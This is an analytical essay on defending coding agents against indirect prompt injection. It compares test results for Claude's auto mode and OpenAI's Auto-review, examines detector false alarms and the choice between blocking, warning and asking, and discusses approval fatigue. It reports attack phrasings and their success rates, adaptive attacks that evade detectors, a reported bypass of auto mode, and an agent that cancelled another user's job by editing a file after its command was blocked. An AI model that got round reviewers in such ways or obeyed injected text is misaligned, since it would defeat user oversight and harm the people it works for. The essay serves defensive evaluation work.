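Tests of complete agents measure the combined result directly. Anthropic commissioned one from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each and withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. An attack succeeded if the agent took an action that would cause irreversible harm outside a test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

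The counts in the table are calculated from Anthropic's percentages.

| System | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models without permission checks | About 2 of 2,160, if these are the same three models | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
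| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, so this test can hardly show how much auto mode adds. The difference between two successes in 2,160 attempts and none is too small to be meaningful. More attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without a reviewer, and Auto-review coincided with about 69% fewer successes. The Claude systems were clearly more resistant overall, but the test provides better evidence that OpenAI's reviewer helps than that Anthropic's does.

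Several conditions limit the comparison between companies. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test didn't include the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic says the results mainly measure the underlying models. OpenAI's models did worse in browser tasks, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test. Anthropic paid for the work and published the account, which doesn't report how many legitimate actions either reviewer blocked in these scenarios.

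### What zero successes can establish

Zero successes do not prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

The bound is about 0.4% if the 720 attempts are independent. But the ten attempts at each scenario use the same planted text and task, so a model that resists the first will probably resist the other nine. In the extreme case, the repetitions add no information, and the bound for 72 scenarios is about 4%.

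The truth probably lies somewhere between these. Statisticians describe the similarity of repeated attempts with a correlation ρ, and for m scenarios with k attempts each, the effective number of independent attempts is approximately:

n = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 720 attempts carry as much information as about 131 independent ones, and the bound is 2.3%. The test provides no way to estimate ρ for the Claude models, because none of the attempts against them succeeded. All of these bounds also assume that future attacks resemble the 72 scenarios, so they don't cover new kinds of attack.

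Repetition affects the other results as well. GPT-5.6 Sol's 42 successes with Auto-review could come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. An attacker who can try ten times needs only one success. Yao and colleagues describe a measure for this, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. (They use it to contrast with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which suits customer service better.) If c of n attempts at a scenario succeeded, the estimate for that scenario is:

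pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With k = n = 10, the average over all scenarios is the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack. For GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, the attack success rate is 5.83%, which is consistent with a share anywhere from 7% to 58%. Anthropic's account doesn't include the results by scenario, which would determine the exact share.

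Reports of no false alarms have the same weakness. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, a test for coding agents, found no false positives with any model in any run. But it has only ten benign samples, so if each counts once, the upper bound on the false-positive rate is 26%.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results, so every system faced attacks tuned for a different target. This is a realistic test of attackers who reuse what has worked elsewhere, but it doesn't show how the newer models, or their reviewers, would do against someone who kept revising an attack until it worked on them.

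In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, the British AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had got past auto mode's reviewer. Anthropic changed the reviewer, and Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks in this second set that it had missed before, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

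The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but these figures combine held-out attacks with the ones Anthropic had used to improve the reviewer. Anthropic doesn't give a separate rate for the held-out set. If auto mode had initially missed 12 of every 100 held-out attacks, it would afterwards have missed about 8, made up of about 6 of the original 12 and 2 that it had previously caught. That would still be an improvement on unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic doesn't report the number of attacks or the effect on false alarms, and it warns that the miss rate does not apply to ordinary traffic.

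The attacks in Apollo's second test did not change in response to the improved reviewer, so the test was not fully adaptive. Adaptive attackers differ in how much they can observe and how many attempts they can make before someone notices. Some learn only whether the agent acted, while others can read the detector's score. If a detector is openly available, anyone can download it and practise on a private copy.

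Even without optimisation, an attack's wording can greatly change the result. Debenedetti and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same attacker goals in four wordings. An order to ignore previous instructions succeeded in 5.4% of cases, while a message presented as an important note from the user succeeded in 57.7%. A developer who tested a defence against only the first wording could report a low attack success rate even if the defence had no effect.

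The attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows about the target. In another of their tests, the attack succeeded 45.8% of the time when it named neither the user nor the model. Naming both correctly raised this only to 47.7%, but using the wrong model name cut it to 23.7%, a drop that an attacker can avoid by finding out which model is running.

Debenedetti and colleagues warn that a defence can easily stop any one fixed attack without being robust, so they designed AgentDojo to let researchers add attacks written for a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that published defences that had done well against fixed attacks failed against adaptive ones. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time, according to Simon Willison (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus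 5 Auto Mode*.

For an adaptive test to be useful, its report has to specify what the attacker could observe and how many attempts it had, since almost any defence will look strong against an attacker that can observe little and try only a few times. The test should also run the complete system, because the action reviewer or sandbox may still stop an attack that gets past a text scanner.

Some attackers may want the detector to flag their text. If every flag stops the task, anyone who can write a comment or send an email can interrupt the agent by including an obvious injection. Debenedetti and colleagues tested GPT-4o with a ProtectAI classifier that stopped the agent whenever it flagged an output. The attack success rate fell to 8%, but the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed correctly also fell, from 50% to 21%.

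## Blocking, warning or asking: what a false alarm costs

How the harness responds to a detector's flag largely determines how much harm a false alarm does, so a detector that raises too many false alarms for one response may be accurate enough for another. The table compares six common responses.

| Response | If the alarm is false | If the alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the task | The user loses the whole task | The attack ends, and so does the task |
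| Drop the flagged text | The agent loses honest information and may fail the task | The agent never reads the attack, but also loses any honest text around it |
| Refuse one action and continue | The agent has to find another way | The action does not run, but the agent may try a different harmful one |
| Add a warning for the model | The prompt gets slightly longer, and the agent may be needlessly cautious | The agent still reads the attack |
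| Ask a person | The person loses time and may pay less attention to the next prompt | The attack stops only if the person recognises it |
| Only log | Someone may have to read the entry later | The attack goes ahead |

In the running example, Microsoft's pattern rules wrongly flag the harmless README. If the harness stops the task, the bug stays unfixed. If it drops the README, the agent has to guess how to install the dependencies. If it adds a warning, the agent can still read the instructions.

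Acting on a correct alarm can also discard useful information. The stranger's comment is on the same page as the bug report, so a harness that drops the whole page also removes the description of the bug.

### Eight real alarms and a hundred false ones

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 tool outputs, and 10 of them contain an attack. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on AgentDojo in Liu's comparison, caught 82.2% of attacks there at a false-positive rate of 1%. At those rates, it would flag about 8 of the 10 attacks and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless outputs, so about one flag in 13 would be correct.

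The damage from false alarms depends partly on how many outputs each task involves. Liu's AgentDojo tasks average about 3.5 outputs, so 10,000 outputs would cover about 2,860 tasks. If every flag stops a task, false alarms would stop at most 100 of them, or 3.5%. A coding agent might read 100 outputs per task, so the same 10,000 outputs would cover only 100 tasks, and false alarms could stop most of them.

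The same 100 false alarms do much less harm with other responses. If the harness only warns the model, the false alarms add 100 short passages to its prompts. If the harness asks a person, it interrupts them 108 times, only 8 of them for real attacks, and the person soon learns that nearly every alarm is false.

### How false alarms add up over a task

False alarms add up over the calls in a task as they do over the segments of a long document. If f is the false-positive rate and each harmless call independently passes with probability 1 − f, the chance of at least one false alarm in n calls is:

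1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

At the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless calls is 33%. To keep that chance below 5%, a detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, or one false alarm in 2,000 harmless calls.

This formula can be checked against Liu's replay of harmless AgentDojo tasks, which gives both the share of outputs each detector flagged and the share of tasks with at least one flag. The third column is calculated with n = 339/97, the average number of outputs per task.

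| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks affected, by the formula | Tasks affected, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| First Prompt Guard | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 32.4% | 28.9% |

The formula's estimate is close for ProtectAI v2 but too high for the first Prompt Guard, whose false alarms cluster in fewer tasks. Prompt Guard flagged about 108 outputs across 52 tasks, while ProtectAI v2 flagged about 102 across 67. Clustering may not explain the whole gap, because tasks also differ in length, which lowers the actual share of tasks with a false alarm even when alarms are independent.

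When false alarms cluster, they affect fewer tasks, but retrying is less useful because a detector that flags one password confirmation will probably flag the next. The operator can add an exception for that kind of output, but this is safe only if strangers can't write to it.

### Stopping the task or dropping the text

The classifier that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in AgentDojo stops the agent at every flag, and it also reduces the number of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated this reduction from AgentDojo's published logs, using 76 tasks and GPT-4o as the agent. The share of tasks completed fell from 67.1% to 42.1%, a loss of 19 tasks.

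Another defence in the same logs used a language model to choose the relevant tools from the task description before the agent started. With it, attack success fell from 45.7% to 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of tasks when there was no attack. This defence doesn't try to recognise attacks, so it raises no false alarms about text, but it can leave out a tool that the agent later needs.

Dropping only the flagged text lets the agent carry on, but this doesn't help much if the task depends on that text. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a detector screened web pages for an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The harness replaced each flagged page with a block notice and let the agent continue. The detector flagged 6.93% of clean pages, and the completion rate on clean tasks fell from 97.85% to 91.21%. That drop of 6.64 percentage points is close to the share of pages flagged, so the agent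 apparently failed nearly every task whose page was blocked.

In return, the detector blocked 94.53% of the original attack pages. It gave much less protection against an attacker who could revise the page. After 64 attempts, attacks succeeded on 84.18% of tasks, compared with 93.55% without the detector. Nearly all successful attacks used pages that the detector had passed.

A correct alarm can prevent the agent from completing even more of the user's tasks. *PIPETTE* (2026) tested Meta's PromptGuard on AgentDojo with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as the agent. The attack, ChatInject, imitates the formatting a model uses to identify who is speaking in a chat. The harness discarded every output that PromptGuard flagged.

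| Qwen3-4B agent | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a defence | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| With PromptGuard | 0.24% | 16.19% | 63.92% |

False alarms can't explain the low 16.19% figure, because the agent completed no fewer tasks with PromptGuard when there was no attack. PromptGuard detected the attacks correctly, but the harness then discarded the legitimate data that came with them. The figure without a defence also overstates how well the agent handled attacks, because it includes tasks in which the agent did what the user wanted but also carried out the attack.

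The result depends on the model and the attack. With Llama-3.1-8B as the agent, PromptGuard lowered completion under the same attack only from 16.67% to 13.57%, but it also lowered completion without an attack from 40.21% to 31.96%.

A cruder detector can have the same effect. *CT0* (2026) tested several guards for an agent, each on 64 AgentDojo episodes that contained an attack. A fixed set of regular expressions stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 user tasks, compared with 42 without a guard.

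### Refusing one action

Auto mode refuses the flagged action and lets the agent continue, which Anthropic calls deny-and-continue. The agent receives the denial as a tool output, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. A false alarm therefore usually means one retry. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user for input, or ends the process if there is no user interface.

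At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls on average before 20 were wrongly denied. The limit of three is easier to reach by mistake, because an agent that retries a blocked action often proposes something similar, which the reviewer may also block.

Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. Auto mode's reviewer missed 17% of real overeager actions in Anthropic's March test. If an agent tried three different harmful actions, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through, there would be a 43% chance that at least one did. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said that agents are designed to look for another path after a denial. In Ji and colleagues' stress test, after the reviewer blocked a command to cancel someone else's job, the agent could still cancel it by editing a file.

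Blocking a harmless command does less damage if the agent can find another way to finish its task. *ParseGap* (2026) tested a command checker called ShellPlan with ten models. None of 90 attack runs succeeded with ShellPlan, compared with 62 of 90 without a checker. The six frontier models completed all 36 of their standard development tasks with or without ShellPlan. The four smaller models completed 18 of 40 harmless tasks with it, down from 33 without it. Some of those 40 tasks were designed to call for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, so the drop partly reflects how well the models recover from a refusal.

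A mistaken refusal is also less disruptive when it blocks a smaller action. Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer refuses individual system calls, and most of its false alarms did not make the tool call fail.

Counting denials does not show how many were justified. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, contained a denial. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the reviewer is doing useful work. But with a 0.4% false-positive rate, false alarms alone would produce a denial in 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 tool calls. Gusto would have to check a sample of the denials to find out how many were correct.

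### Warning the model

When auto mode's scanner flags a tool output, Claude Code still passes the output to the agent, but adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. Similarly, when the reviewer finds a problem in a subagent's work, the main agent receives the results with a security warning, so a false alarm doesn't waste that work.

With a warning, the agent in the running example could still read the bug report. But it would also read the stranger's comment, so its protection would depend on heeding the warning. Neither of Anthropic's two main accounts of auto mode measures how much the warning helps by itself. The Trajectory Labs test, for example, measured the combined effect of the warning, the action reviewer and the models' own resistance.

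*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) comes closest to testing such a warning in isolation. It added a protective instruction to the prompt of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, which then summarised texts containing a planted tool call. The model issued the planted call in 20 of 144 attempts without the instruction and 18 of 144 with it. A simple 95% interval for the difference runs from a reduction of about 9 percentage points to an increase of about 6, so the instruction could still have a moderate effect. The instruction was also in every protected prompt, whereas auto mode adds its warning only after a detector flags something.

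Two other defences each resemble part of auto mode's warning, but neither uses a detector. Spotlighting marks tool outputs as data, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after them. The table gives attack success rates on AgentDojo from the GPT-4o logs described above and from *PIPETTE*, which averaged over five attacks.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 33.3% |
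| Spotlighting | 40.2% | 29.1% |
| Sandwiching | 25.4% | 17.1% |

Repeating the user's request helped far more than marking the text in both tests. When no attack was present, GPT-4o completed more of its tasks with the repeated request (82.9%, up from 67.1%), and Qwen3-4B completed almost as many as before. This suggests that the reminder of the user's request may be the more useful part of a warning. However, both defences applied to every output, and a warning that appears only occasionally might work better or worse.

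### Reporting a threat without blocking it

A harness that only logs alarms never interrupts legitimate work, so operators can measure a detector's false-positive rate this way before they let it block anything. But someone has to read the log and act on it.

Skill hubs show how this can fail. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Skill hubs are public sites for sharing skills, and they run detectors on the skills and show users the resulting reports. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, collected about 84,000 of these reports from one hub, ClawHub. One detector, skillspector, reported some risk in 91.4% of skills and recommended against installing 45.8%, so a user who followed its advice would have to avoid nearly half of the hub's skills.

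Genuinely malicious skills appear to be much rarer. An earlier survey that Yang and colleagues cite found 157 confirmed cases among 98,380 skills. The best detector in their own comparison caught 93.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of benign ones. If it performed equally well on the surveyed skills, about one flag in 43 would be correct. The survey may have missed some malicious skills, in which case a somewhat larger share of the flags would be correct.

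Yang and colleagues then examined why four detectors, run in modes that use a language model, let malicious skills through. In 64.3% to 90.4% of the misses, depending on the detector, it had found the threat but either rated it too low to block the skill or dismissed it during a later review. For example, skill-vetter detected that a skill would download and run unverified code, but only advised the user to remove that step or check the code first. In 92 other cases, it detected malicious instructions but dismissed them because the skill itself contained no code to carry them out. The stranger's comment in the running example has the same form, since the harmful script is at an outside address.

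Raising the severity grades would block many benign skills. One rule, which flags undeclared network access, matched 48.3% of malicious skills but also 29.3% of benign ones. Yang and colleagues got better results by telling skill-vetter to consider whether a sensitive operation served the skill's purpose, and to check its reasons before dismissing a threat. On one set of 150 malicious and 150 benign skills, with GPT-5.4 as the model, average false alarms fell from 66.3 to 8.7 and misses from 10.7 to 6.3. But with Qwen3.6 on an unfamiliar test set, skill-vetter missed slightly more attacks with the new instructions than before.

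### What people do with permission prompts

Asking a person seems the safest response to an uncertain alarm, provided the person reads the prompt. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. But users may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different one, so the two rates are hard to compare.

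An experiment Anthropic commissioned gives more direct evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code in a test environment. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Auto mode's reviewer also judged them.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
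|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check, since they blocked only six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. They also blocked fewer dangerous commands as they worked, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

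These figures come from an artificial setting. The testers may have been less careful than developers whose own files were at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, although not for what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic, which sells the product that did well, doesn't report in its account how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer blocked in this experiment. The test also used clearly dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how either would handle ambiguous ones.

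Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work, so auto mode may not explain the gap.

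Users who tire of prompts can also switch them off, so a false alarm may lead a user to remove the check that would have caught a later attack. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for Bash. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. It doesn't specify whether these two percentages are shares of all users or of those who wrote rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

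Independent studies support the idea of approval fatigue, though none repeats the experiment. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. The study warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a harness should not readily turn a user's past approvals into permanent rules. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users auto-approved actions more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may be replacing individual approvals with looser supervision.

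*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files, so the user didn't have enough information to decide properly. Some reports fell into both groups.

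Even people who look carefully can miss problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an agent on programming tasks, and some of its results contained defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. They were checking finished work rather than approving commands, but people may make similar mistakes when asked to approve a plausible command.

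Better prompts might help, and *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that they show whether the user could undo the action. Writing rules in advance reduces the number of prompts, but a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation, according to a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

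### When asking is worth it

A simple model of expected cost shows how these findings affect the choice between allowing, blocking and asking. Let p be the probability that an action is an attack that would succeed, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of blocking a harmless action. Asking a person costs c each time, and the person stops a share w of attacks. If the person approves all harmless actions, the expected costs are:

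- Allow: pL
- Block: (1 − p)C
- Ask: p(1 − w)L + c

Asking has a lower expected loss than allowing when p > c / (wL), and a lower expected loss than blocking when p < (C − c) / ((1 − w)L + C). The table uses illustrative, unmeasured values of L = 1,000, C = 5 and c = 0.5. The first two values of w come from the experiment with paid testers, and the third is an assumption about a very attentive reviewer.

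| Share of attacks the person stops (w) | Allow | Ask | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (after 50 prompts) | p below 0.50% | Never | p above 0.50% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | p below 0.37% | p from 0.37% to 0.52% | p above 0.52% |
| 80% (assumed) | p below 0.06% | p from 0.06% to 2.2% | p above 2.2% |

With inattentive reviewers, asking is the best choice only in a very narrow range. It can be the best choice only if w, the share of attacks the person stops, is greater than c(L + C) / (LC), which is about 10% with these values. When L is much larger than C, this threshold is close to c/C, the cost of asking divided by the cost of a wrongful block.

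In the earlier example with 10 attacks in 10,000 outputs, about 7.6% of flagged outputs contained an attack. If all of those attacks would succeed, p is 7.6%, and blocking has the lowest expected loss in all three rows. Although 12 of every 13 flags are false, a wrongful block does so much less harm here than a successful attack that many false alarms are acceptable.

The answer changes if blocking stops the whole task and so raises the loss from a false alarm from 5 to 100. At p = 7.6%, the expected loss is then about 92 for blocking and 76 for allowing. For asking, it is about 66 with the testers' average attention and about 16 with an attentive reviewer. Asking is therefore less necessary when the harness can refuse a single action with little disruption than when it can only stop the task.

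The best response also depends on how well the agent's model resists attacks on its own. If it would resist 19 of every 20, p falls from 7.6% to 0.38%. Blocking is then no longer the best response, even with a penalty of only 5, because most of the attacks it prevents would have failed anyway.

Operators rarely know p or L precisely, and the model holds w and c fixed although both can change. Each unnecessary prompt is likely to reduce the attention the next one gets. A person is therefore most useful when prompts are rare and the possible loss is large. Some customers in Vorwerck's article work this way. An engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve actions that contact other people, such as sending an email.
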